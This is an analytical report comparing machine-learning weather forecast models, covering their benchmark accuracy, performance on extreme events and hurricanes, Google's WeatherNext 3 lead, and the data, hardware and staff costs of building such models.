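HRES had an anomaly correlation of 0.514 at ten days in 2020. With $a=1$, the formula gives an RMSE of 811, which is 0.986 times the seasonal average's error of 823. The actual RMSE was 805. Shrinking every departure by about half would reduce the RMSE to about 706, below GraphCast's 734, without adding any information about the weather.

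At five days the correlation was 0.929, and the same adjustment would lower the error by less than 2 per cent. Smoothing only the small, unpredictable details could lower it somewhat more. GraphCast's 10 per cent advantage over HRES at five days therefore probably reflects a better forecast. Ten-day comparisons are not very informative unless both models smooth to the same degree. Rasp uses three-day scores for his charts for the same reason.

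Smoothing tends to create gaps between models, such as the one between FuXi and GraphCast at ten days, so it does not explain why the models were close in accuracy. Fudan's team trained a separate version of FuXi for days five to ten, which could learn to smooth more heavily.

### Shared data and a coarse grid

WeatherBench 2 does bring the scores closer together by comparing forecasts on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, which leaves out finer detail. Mosaic runs on a 1.5-degree grid, six times as coarse as GraphCast's, and still had a lower one-day error for Z500, though GraphCast had the lower error for temperature near the ground. Rasp and colleagues found that the relative differences between models are similar at other resolutions, so the coarse grid probably isn't hiding a large gap between the main models, most of which use 0.25 degrees.

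The models are also trained and tested on the same dataset, ERA5, which reflects characteristics of the physics-based system that produced it. As a result, their errors rise and fall in the same six-hour pattern. ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour windows that begin at 09 and 21 UTC. A forecast that starts at midnight stays within one window for its first six hours, so the network only has to imitate ECMWF's model. The next six hours cross into a new window, where new observations have corrected ERA5, so the network also has to predict the correction.

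Tests on Mosaic suggest that competent designs tend to reach similar accuracy when they share their data. Its developers changed one part at a time, including the network's size, the type of attention, the training method and the number of past moments used as input. Except for one version that was too small to train properly, all the versions had average six-hour forecast errors within 6 per cent of one another. That range is about as wide as the gap between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in five-day forecasts.

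### Had the models reached the limit of predictability?

Chaos could also have made the models look similarly accurate. It limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, and the usual estimate of that limit is about 15 days. If the models were all near the limit, even a much better method would gain very little.

The models of 2022 were similar in accuracy, but later scores count against the explanation that they were close to the limit. FGN, which came two and a half years after GraphCast, had a 16 per cent smaller error at one day, and PARADIS beat GraphCast by 6 per cent at three days.

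At longer lead times, a large part of the error comes from the starting state, which no developer controlled. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, measured this effect in GraphCast. For forecasts from 2020, they worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved each one. These changes cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

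Nobody could do this in real time, because the method uses the weather that followed. It may also compensate for GraphCast's faults, since a change to the starting state can cancel a mistake the network would make later. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same altered states to Pangu-Weather, and its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at around four days. So the changes seem to have corrected some real errors in ERA5, but much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

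In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state grew far too slowly, which is another reason for caution. In the real atmosphere and in detailed physics-based models, very small errors grow extremely fast at first, and this limits predictability. If they grew as slowly as they do in Pangu-Weather, forecasts could keep improving without limit as observations improved. But when the initial errors were as large as today's analysis errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a physics-based model.

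A network of this kind is therefore a poor tool for finding how far ahead weather can be predicted, and the 30-day result does not prove that forecasters could ever predict it that far ahead. But the experiments help explain why the models' scores are similar. Two good models that use the same imperfect analysis start with the same error, and by day ten that error can affect their accuracy more than the differences between their designs do.

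### Storm Ciarán

Average scores are a poor measure of how well models forecast the rare weather that does the most damage. Storm Ciarán hit northern Europe in November 2023, killing at least 16 people and cutting off power to about 1.2 million households in France. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, compared forecasts of the storm from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the first two versions of FourCastNet. The storm was a fair test because it came after the period covered by all the models' training data.

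Forecasts that started two days before the peak got the track about right. The four models predicted a final central pressure of 951 to 955 hPa, and the actual pressure was 954 hPa. The physics-based models did no better on pressure, predicting 950 to 953 hPa.

The winds were a different matter.

| Source | Peak wind, metres per second |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 34 |
| HRES | 36 |
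| ERA5 | 30 |
| Four machine-learning models | 25–26 |

All four machine-learning models forecast wind speeds about 8 metres per second too low, and their forecasts were within about 1 metre per second of each other. According to a common rule, losses rise with the cube of the wind speed once it passes a damaging level. Under that rule, a wind forecast that is a quarter too low would underestimate losses by more than half.

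ERA5's wind was also too weak, but that explains only part of the error. Charlton-Perez and colleagues found that forecasts from the physics-based system behind ERA5, which has a similar resolution, did not have the same fault. All four networks made the storm's fronts too broad and weak, so they missed the narrow band of strongest wind. This is consistent with the smoothing that comes from training to minimize average error.

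### Heatwaves and records

The results for other extremes are mixed. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) covers the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, when Canada reached 49.6 °C and broke its national record by 4.6 degrees. HRES had smaller errors than FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast up to 6.5 days ahead, although the machine-learning models did better in an ordinary summer. FourCastNet had the largest errors. But in the February 2021 winter storm in North America, the machine-learning models were substantially better than HRES.

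Three events are too few to settle the question, so other researchers have studied many record-breaking events together. Zhang and colleagues considered only the occasions when a record was broken and found that HRES forecast them better than the machine-learning models did. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, argue that this selection favours bold forecasts. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well on this test, because it leaves out false alarms.

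Biegert and colleagues included every day of their test period in 2020 and turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities. For each place, variable and lead time, they looked at what happened after forecasts of different sizes, then fitted probabilities so that a higher forecast never made a high outcome less likely. Finally, they scored these probabilities with a version of the CRPS that counts only the extreme part of the range.

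GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested. For the most extreme 1 per cent of values, FuXi was best at 28 per cent of locations, GraphCast at 26 per cent and HRES at 19 per cent. The differences between the leading models were again small.

The two findings are compatible. Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same year that they scored, so their method measures how much information a forecast contains after ideal correction. If GraphCast predicted 36 °C before a 40 °C record, a forecaster who knew that it tended to predict extreme heat too low could still issue a warning, but someone who read only the raw number would not. In a parallel study of records in 2022, the same group found that the machine-learning models predicted records less often than HRES. The machine-learning models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES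 were mostly false alarms.

### Did the models fail in the same way?

The machine-learning models share several faults. The clearest is that they underestimate extremes, but they also tend to forecast temperatures typical of an earlier climate. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested Pangu-Weather and the second version of FourCastNet on northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Both were too cold over land, and their temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The probable cause is the training data that both developers used, which has its midpoint in the late 1990s.

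The size of this fault differed between models, however. In nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet was too cold by 0.45 °C on average and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C. For the hottest tenth of forecasts, FourCastNet's error was 0.91 °C and Pangu-Weather's was 0.34 °C.

Other faults affected only some models. In WeatherBench 2, GraphCast and Keisler's model increasingly underestimated wind speed at longer lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. For the 2021 heatwave, FourCastNet underestimated the area of extreme heat, while some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts overestimated it.

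The models also share only some of their bad forecast days. Rasp and colleagues followed six-day forecasts for Europe through 2020. Around 19 March, the physics-based and machine-learning models all did badly, which suggests a problem with the starting state or weather that was hard for any model to predict. On 11 August, HRES and ENS failed but the machine-learning models still did well. In early October, after Storm Alex, HRES correctly predicted that a separate area of low pressure would form over the English Channel, while the machine-learning models kept it connected to a trough stretching down from Iceland.

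These shared faults matter to anyone who treats agreement between models as a reason to trust a forecast. For Storm Ciarán, models from Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind agreed on the peak wind to within about 1 metre per second, yet all of them could have misled a forecaster.

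## Has one developer pulled ahead in daily use?

Google has probably pulled ahead. Its model gave the most accurate hurricane tracks of any single model in the US National Hurricane Center's final figures for 2025. Its newest system, WeatherNext 3, beat ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble by about 10 per cent in Google's own test in 2026. These results are the strongest objection to the view that weather forecasting has no single leader. But the best-known result, an error less than half that of the main US weather model, exaggerates Google's lead because the US model had a very bad year and the comparison was with physics-based models, not with other machine-learning models.

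### The 2025 hurricane season

Google DeepMind began issuing tropical cyclone forecasts in June 2025. Near the end of the Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami compared several models on 13 storms. DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported these figures and noted that they did not include ECMWF's model.

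NHC's final figures are close to McNoldy's and include ECMWF's physics-based model. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position, using the same set of forecasts for every model. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles. HCCA is a weighted blend of other models that corrects for their past errors.

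| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| NHC's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| *Number of forecasts* | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

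At five days, the lead time quoted in the headlines, DeepMind was level with ECMWF's physics-based model and slightly behind NHC's forecasters. The GFS was much less accurate. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes 2025 as the GFS's worst hurricane season in over two decades. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the model's average error at four to seven days by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Without that storm, its five-day error would have been closer to 300 nautical miles.

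DeepMind's main advantage in the Atlantic was in forecasts one to three days ahead. Its errors in those forecasts were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than those of the official forecast and at least 30 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. In the eastern Pacific it was also well ahead at longer range, with a five-day error of 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast and 136 for the physics-based model.

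The difference between the two oceans may be partly luck. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic cover only about 15 days of storms, and one badly forecast storm can change the average a lot.

DeepMind was also good at intensity, the storm's maximum sustained wind. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, its average error was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's and half that of ECMWF's physics-based model. In NHC's final figures, it beat the official intensity forecast at only three of eight lead times, although Local 10 reported that it did so at most of them. In the eastern Pacific, specialised hurricane models did better than DeepMind beyond two days.

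NHC's figures are independent in that Google did not produce them, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers developed the hurricane model closely with scientists at NHC and at a Colorado State University institute. Jonathan Martinez, the second author of NHC's report, works at that institute. NHC applies the same rules to every model, so the collaboration is unlikely to have biased the scores, although it may have helped Google build what forecasters need.

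### Hurricane forecasts from other machine-learning models

DeepMind's is the only machine-learning model in NHC's final tables. Cangialosi and colleagues included only models that were available for at least two-thirds of the season's forecasts, and they note that some AI systems did not reach forecasters reliably.

A separate comparison by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and Mark DeMaria did include ECMWF's AIFS. Across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, both AIFS and Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than NHC's official forecast.

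AIFS predicted hurricane intensity no better than a simple statistical baseline. Local 10 attributes this mainly to the model's training on ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, and to the smoothing that comes from minimising error. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding a public archive of past storms and their peak winds to the training data.

ECMWF began to close this gap in August 2026, when it introduced a small correction that runs after the forecast. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the correction cut AIFS's intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single AIFS forecast, and hurricane forecasters rely more on ensembles.

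In August 2026 Ferran Alet and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on Google's hurricane forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), they found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. NHC's Atlantic figures support this if the earlier model is ECMWF's physics-based one, which had a two-day error of 65.2 nautical miles, compared with DeepMind's three-day error of 66.5. The gain over the official forecast was less than half a day.

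### The 2026 season

DeepMind led again in 2026. In Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, its five-day track error was up to 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. HCCA was better on intensity. The figures don't include AIFS or ECMWF's physics-based model, so they don't show how far DeepMind was ahead of its closest rivals.

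Comparisons with NHC's own forecasts are also becoming harder to interpret, because those forecasts now depend partly on DeepMind's model. NHC's forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 NHC added DeepMind's to some of its blends.

The best evidence for comparing rival models in 2026 comes from Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October. HurriLab, a private company, scored several ensembles on track error and the spread of their forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that Google's models came first, ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble second and the new US one third. The physics-based ensembles from both agencies were far behind, and they predicted landfall at least 24 hours later than it happened.

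HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the introduction of AI models at NHC, so he knows them well but may not be neutral about their value. The comparison also covers only one storm, Isaias. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) says it was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year. Another storm could easily change the order of the three machine-learning ensembles, though their large advantage over physics-based models fits the 2025 results.

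### What WeatherNext 3 adds

Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the model supplies forecasts to Search, Maps, Gemini and Google Cloud. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps the CRPS training method of WeatherNext 2 but has a larger network and uses new kinds of data. Its first author, Stephan Rasp, led WeatherBench 2.

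One new input is satellite imagery. ECMWF produces a global analysis every six hours and takes about three hours to publish it, so the latest one describes the atmosphere 6 to 12 hours ago. Images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, arrive hourly, with a delay of about an hour.

At 14 UTC, for example, the latest analysis is from 06 UTC. WeatherNext 3 takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, which is valid for 08 UTC, and adds satellite images from 08 to 13 UTC. Google can therefore start a new forecast every hour instead of every six. To measure the benefit, Rasp and colleagues ran the same model with only four starts a day. Hourly starts improved rain forecasts as much as shortening the lead time by two to three hours would, mostly in the early part of the forecast.

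Surface variables now have hourly values on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km), the same spacing as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Variables above the surface remain on a 0.25-degree grid.

Google also trained the model on readings from weather stations. About 5,000 of these are at airports, and in 2024 about 15,000 more belonged to regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America. A separate part of the model estimates temperature and humidity at any point on Earth from the forecast, the point's elevation and whether it is on land. Early versions had large errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Google reduced these errors by adding 2,000 random points an hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data.

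### Google's results on past weather

Rasp and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on 2024. For variables well above the ground, its CRPS was roughly 5 per cent better than that of WeatherNext 2, which they equate to gaining six hours of lead time. Forecasts of hurricane tracks and intensities improved only slightly. This agrees with HurriLab's finding that the current versions of Google's model were almost tied on Isaias.

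The gains near the ground were much larger. At airport stations that the team had kept out of training, the CRPS for temperature was up to 30 per cent lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. However, the ECMWF forecasts in this test were corrected only for elevation, and forecasters have used local station readings to correct model output for decades. A user of ECMWF's forecasts could close part of that 40 per cent gap with an ordinary local correction.

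The results for rain depend heavily on which data the forecasts are compared with. Early in the forecast, WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS by up to 60 per cent against IMERG (a NASA estimate based on satellites), up to 30 per cent against US ground radar, and up to 10 per cent against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 was trained partly on IMERG, which gives it an advantage on that test. The radar and gauge results are therefore safer guides, although Google's summary highlights IMERG.

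WeatherNext 3 also has visible faults. Its individual rain forecasts show faint hexagonal patterns from the network's internal mesh, and its station temperature forecasts can jump every six hours. These faults matter less to users who need only the probability of an event at one place.

### Six weeks against ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble

In Google's most useful test, Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 in real time with a current rival, the May 2026 version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble. The test ran from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was better on every variable above the surface, by about 10 per cent on average over the first week of the forecast. It was also better at predicting temperature, humidity and wind at weather stations, and rain at rain gauges.

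The comparison seems reasonably fair above the surface, where the team judged each system against the version of ECMWF's analysis that suited it. At the surface, AIFS ENS was at a disadvantage because the team had to convert its forecasts to a finer grid. Even after the team allowed for this, WeatherNext 3 still won on most surface variables. But six weeks in one season is a short test, and Google chose the dates and the metrics.

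AIFS ENS did well against Google's previous model. It was about level with WeatherNext 2 on temperature at stations, slightly worse on wind and better on rain. The version of WeatherNext 2 tested may have done worse because it had not been trained on data from ECMWF's system after that system's upgrade in May 2026.

### Independent rankings

Google's claim to lead the whole field, not just ECMWF, relies on Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a public ranking that scores AI and physics-based forecasts every day. Google says WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global model in the ranking, but doesn't say by how much. In a field this close, the lead could be 1 per cent or 15 per cent.

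Brightband is a start-up that develops its own AI weather forecasts, so it may compete with Google as well as judge its models, and it has no obvious reason to favour Google. However, one of its founders is Ryan Keisler, whose 2022 model influenced GraphCast, and the WeatherNext 3 team thanks him in its paper. Brightband's scoring tools are open, which makes deliberate bias harder to hide.

*RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights on the weather of 2025. It did not include WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext 3. The table gives six models' errors in forecasts five days ahead, started from ECMWF's operational analysis.

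| Model | Z500 error (m²/s²) | Temperature error about 1.5 km up (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 259 | 1.59 |
| AIFS | 271 | 1.64 |
| Aurora | 272 | 1.61 |
| FuXi | 277 | 1.75 |
| GraphCast | 285 | 1.71 |
| Pangu-Weather | 365 | 2.17 |

The four best models on Z500 came from four different developers and were within 7 per cent of one another. FengWu's first place deserves some caution because Lei Bai and Tao Han, who co-wrote RealBench, also helped develop FengWu. Pangu-Weather's poor result probably reflects the test more than the model, since Li and colleagues describe every ten-day forecast as 40 six-hour steps and Pangu-Weather is most accurate with 24-hour steps.

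RealBench also helps explain why Google's training on station readings was so effective. Li and colleagues compared ERA5 with readings from more than 10,000 stations and found a typical temperature difference of 2.14 °C. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still be wrong by about that much at a typical station.

ECMWF also runs a contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, a range that Google's 15-day forecasts barely reach. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists leading teams from China, Europe and the United States among the speakers at the contest's first-year review in September 2026. This is weak evidence of how far apart the teams are, but it suggests that no country is the only leader in forecasting at that range.

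### WindBorne, Nvidia and ECMWF

Several of Google's rivals were working with raw observations before WeatherNext 3 came out. The start-up WindBorne, which collects data with its own weather balloons, released WeatherMesh-6 in June 2026. Rasp and colleagues cite it among the systems that use a network to turn observations into an analysis, but they did not test it.

WindBorne Systems reports in *WeatherMesh Benchmarks* that the average of its ensemble is 23.8 per cent better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at one day and 15.1 per cent better at ten days. But WindBorne scores both against ERA5, which makes ECMWF's forecasts look worse in the first days. For HRES in 2022, this choice probably raised the one-day Z500 error by about 17 per cent. If the same effect applies here, WindBorne's one-day advantage would shrink to about 11 per cent.

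Semafor reports a much bolder claim, that WindBorne's five-day forecasts are as accurate as the one-day forecasts of physics-based models. That cannot be true of the large-scale weather, because HRES's five-day error for Z500 is about seven times its one-day error, and WindBorne claims an improvement of only around 20 per cent at five days. The claim might hold for something narrower, such as temperature at certain stations, where even a one-day forecast has a sizeable error.

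Nvidia released a new group of models called Earth-2 in January 2026. That month its researchers published papers on a medium-range ensemble model and on HealDA, a network that estimates the state of the atmosphere from observations. Google's team cites both papers but did not test either model, so its results don't show whether WeatherNext 3 is ahead of Nvidia's models.

ECMWF has gone further than Google in forecasting directly from observations. WeatherNext 3 still needs ECMWF's analysis, which it updates with satellite images. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that starts forecasts without an analysis and was trained without reanalysis. It works through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, then predicts what the instruments will measure next.

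By November 2026, ECMWF was running two versions of AI-DOP every day, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km. Forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to starting one every half hour. But the prototype uses only some of the available observations, and ECMWF has not shown that the prototype can match its main systems. AI-DOP could help ECMWF overtake Google, but it does not currently rival WeatherNext 3.

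### How large and lasting is Google's advantage?

Google's advantage over ECMWF is moderate for general weather. If a 5 per cent advantage equals six hours of lead time, a 10 per cent advantage equals about 12 hours, twice GraphCast's lead over Pangu-Weather in 2022, although the two estimates use different scores. For hurricane tracks, AIFS is close behind Google and also beats the official forecast, but Google's advantage in forecasting intensity is much larger.

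Google's advantage has lasted longer than any single model's lead. WeatherNext 3 beat WeatherNext 2 by about 5 per cent and AIFS ENS by about 10, which implies that WeatherNext 2 was still about 5 per cent better than AIFS ENS for the weather above the surface, even though WeatherNext 2's method was public 11 months before ECMWF's upgrade. This inference is rough because the two tests covered different years, but it suggests that ECMWF was more than a year behind Google when WeatherNext 3 came out.

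Google has kept its lead by replacing its models before rivals had clearly surpassed them, first with GenCast and then with WeatherNext 2, although ECMWF may have matched it for a few months in early 2025. If Google stopped improving its models, it would probably lose that lead within a year or two, because it has published its methods and most of the station and cyclone records come from public archives. One exception is a rainfall dataset that Google made for itself with a separate AI model.

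Whether Google leads everyone is less clear. The evidence is strong for hurricanes and fairly good against ECMWF, but no published test compares Google directly with Nvidia's or WindBorne's latest models. The daily ranking that Google cites is the only independent evidence for its broader claim. It supports first place, but without the margin it doesn't show a large lead.

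## What did a team need in order to build one?

In 2022 a team could build a global weather model with free data, rented processors and a few people. Ryan Keisler's model cost about 370 dollars to train, and at the same rates even Huawei's would have cost about 390,000 dollars. These low costs explain why so many developers could enter the field, but not why the models arrived when they did, because the ERA5 dataset had been public for about two years before the first strong models appeared.

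### Free data

Training data was the most expensive thing a team needed, but developers got it for free. Governments had already paid for the satellites, balloons and weather stations, and for decades of work on the forecast model that turns their readings into a complete picture of the atmosphere. ECMWF produced the ERA5 dataset with the version of its model that ran for most of 2016, so a network trained on the dataset's snapshots from 1985 still benefits from later advances in modelling. Lam and colleagues write that their approach "depends critically" on data of this kind and shouldn't be seen as a replacement for conventional forecasting.

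Keisler and Huawei's team both downloaded ERA5 from a public website, the Copernicus Climate Data Store. The full archive is larger than 2,000 terabytes, according to Bi and colleagues, but nobody needed more than a small part of it. Keisler used 2.1 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. *ArchesWeatherGen* describes a model that needs 1 terabyte of data on a 1.5-degree grid, and gives a figure 36 times as large for the equivalent data at the full 0.25-degree resolution.

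Lam and colleagues state that the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0) covers the ECMWF data they used, including ERA5. It lets anyone copy and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. Under that licence, a company can train a model on ERA5 and sell the forecasts without negotiating with ECMWF.

Even with free access, the developers depended on ECMWF's computers. ECMWF's data-handling systems were unavailable from September to November, when Huawei's team wanted to compare Pangu-Weather with the physics-based forecasts of 2018. The team had to take some of the missing scores from WeatherBench and read others off the plots in the FourCastNet paper.

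A team could train a model on ERA5 alone, but running it every morning also required a current analysis. Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction* that the real-time ECMWF data they needed had only just become available to groups like theirs. They made their daily forecasts using the starting data for the main US model, the GFS, which were already free. Keisler had done the same in January 2022 with a version of his model trained on 712 GFS forecasts.

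### WeatherBench

ERA5 was free but awkward to work with. Forty years of data for a single vertical level take up almost 700 gigabytes, and a newcomer to meteorology would not know which of its hundreds of variables mattered. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) provided a prepared version of the data that anyone could use.

WeatherBench provided ERA5 data on three coarser grids, of 32 × 64, 64 × 128 and 128 × 256 points. The dimensions are powers of two because many image-processing networks repeatedly halve the size of their input. The dataset included 13 of ERA5's 37 pressure levels and a selection of variables chosen on meteorological grounds, with one file per variable per year. All the variables on the coarsest grid took up 191 gigabytes.

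WeatherBench also came with scoring code, tutorials and baseline results from linear regression, a neural network and physics-based models, so researchers could see at once whether a new method beat the existing ones. Rasp and colleagues had in mind the effect of ImageNet, the shared collection of labelled photographs that had let image-recognition researchers compare their methods.

None of the four strong models of 2022 trained on these coarse files. Their developers took finer data directly from ERA5 but kept parts of WeatherBench. Keisler, for example, used the same 13 levels as WeatherBench and took his rivals' scores from its website. WeatherBench probably helped most by supplying meteorological judgement to people who lacked it.

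### Training hardware and its price

The papers report training time on different chips, so the raw hours aren't comparable. Nvidia's A100 is newer and faster than its V100, and the TPU v4 is Google's chip. *ArchesWeatherGen* converts the published training times to days on a single V100. Its figures imply that one day on an A100 equals two days on a V100, and one day on a TPU v4 equals three.

Keisler supplies a price. He used one A100 for 5.5 days, or 132 hours, and paid Google's cloud service about 370 dollars, which is 2.80 dollars an hour. At that rate, FourCastNet's 16 hours on 64 A100s would have cost

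$$64 \times 16 \times 2.80 \approx 2{,}900\ \text{dollars}$$

Each of Pangu-Weather's four networks took about 15 days on 192 V100s. Dividing by two to convert to A100s gives

$$\frac{192 \times 15 \times 4}{2} \times 24 \times 2.80 \approx 387{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

The table applies the same method to the other models. A dash marks an uncertain figure.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours | V100-days | Rough price in dollars |
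|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 132 | 11 | 370 |
| FourCastNet | 64 A100 | 16 hours | 1,024 | 85 | 2,900 |
| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100 | 4 × 15 days | 276,480 | 11,520 | 390,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | about 4 weeks | 21,504 | 2,688 | 90,000 |
| FuXi | – | – | – | 52 | 1,700 |
| NeuralGCM (finer version) | – | – | – | 16,128 | 540,000 |
| GenCast | – | – | – | about 900 | 30,000 |

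*ArchesWeatherGen* lists Pangu-Weather at 2,880 V100-days, but that covers only one of Pangu-Weather's four networks, so this table shows four times that amount. The GenCast figure is inferred from the same paper, which reports that its own model took 45 V100-days and that GenCast needed about 20 times as much.

Training compute and accuracy are only weakly related in this table. Pangu-Weather took about four times as much computing to train as GraphCast, but GraphCast was more accurate. FuXi came within 2 per cent of GraphCast's five-day error with about a fiftieth of the computing. Even if FuXi's figure leaves out part of the training and is several times too low, the model took little computing to train. NeuralGCM took the most because its physics solver has to run throughout training.

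These prices cover only the final training run. Keisler got to his design through many small experiments. DeepMind trained several other versions of GraphCast for its tests, so the whole project must have used several times the computing in the table. The companies also owned their chips, so their costs differed from what a customer would pay. Still, a year's salaries for GraphCast's 18 authors would have come to far more than 90,000 dollars.

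Training a machine-learning weather model takes little energy compared with what weather centres already use. Pathak and colleagues estimate that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as a single ten-day forecast from a 50-member ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model.

Even so, the companies felt constrained. Bi and colleagues say their budget allowed at most 100 passes through the data. GraphCast was limited more by memory than by money. Lam and colleagues kept the network small enough to fit on the chips, and call it the largest they could practically build.

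Running a model takes even less computing than building it. Radford and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather needs a processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and the version of GraphCast for daily use needs 35. Price and colleagues report that a 15-day GenCast forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's newer chips.

### How many people, and did they know meteorology?

Keisler worked alone. Pangu-Weather's paper has six authors, FourCastNet's has 13 and GraphCast's has 18. Author counts are a rough measure of effort, since some authors contribute little and other people help without being listed. In the GraphCast paper, Lam and colleagues thank 23 people by name for advice and feedback, along with "countless others" at ECMWF and Google's parent company.

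None of the four papers' 38 authors lists a weather service as an employer. All six of Huawei's authors worked for its cloud-computing business, and they describe computer vision as the field most similar to weather forecasting. The papers don't list degrees, though, so they don't show what share of the authors had trained in meteorology.

Some of the others had worked on weather before, though few members of their teams were meteorologists. Jaideep Pathak, the first author of the FourCastNet paper, had co-written a 2020 paper on a global forecast model based on machine learning, and his co-author Ashesh Chattopadhyay had published several papers on related problems. At DeepMind, Suman Ravuri, Matthew Willson and Remi Lam had worked on a 2021 system that used radar images to forecast rain a short time ahead.

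Teams could also get meteorological advice without hiring anyone. Stephan Rasp commented on Keisler's paper before its release, and ECMWF staff advised DeepMind's team. These experts were helping people whose models would compete with their own.

Keisler's model is the best test of how small a team could be. He compared its forecasts outside the tropics with those of the physics-based models that the US weather agency and ECMWF ran in 2020. He moved his scores six hours earlier to offset the advantage his model gained by starting from ERA5. With that correction, it generally did better than the US model but worse than ECMWF's.

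One person with a rented chip could therefore beat a national weather agency on some standard scores. But the comparison used a coarse grid, and Keisler's model did not include rainfall or separate surface variables. The models that ran at ERA5's full resolution in 2022 all came from companies with several researchers and dozens of chips.

### What did the developers hope to gain?

The papers describe scientific and public benefits. Pathak and colleagues write that faster forecasts could improve disaster warnings and help plan wind farms. Lam and colleagues describe GraphCast as a step towards networks that can simulate other complicated systems, such as those in climate, ecology, energy and agriculture.

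Nvidia had an apparent commercial interest in machine-learning weather models because it sells chips used to train and run them. The FourCastNet paper reports a speed-up of about 45,000 times per computer over conventional models, and a weather service that wants such a speed-up has to buy or rent processors of the kind Nvidia makes. Three of the four strong models of 2022, including Huawei's, were trained on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia stood to gain even when a rival's model was better. It has since built its Earth-2 range of weather models.

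Huawei's team trained Pangu-Weather on Huawei Cloud's cluster. Bi and colleagues compare the model to the large pre-trained networks that companies were building for language and images. Cloud providers rent such networks to customers, and an accurate weather model would be a good advertisement for that service, although Bi and colleagues don't say so.

The GraphCast paper presents the model as a scientific advance, and within four years Google was using a later model in Search, Maps and its cloud business.

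ECMWF had a different reason. Its job is to produce good forecasts for its member states, so it couldn't ignore a method that matched its main product with less computing, even though it had earlier judged the idea a poor investment.

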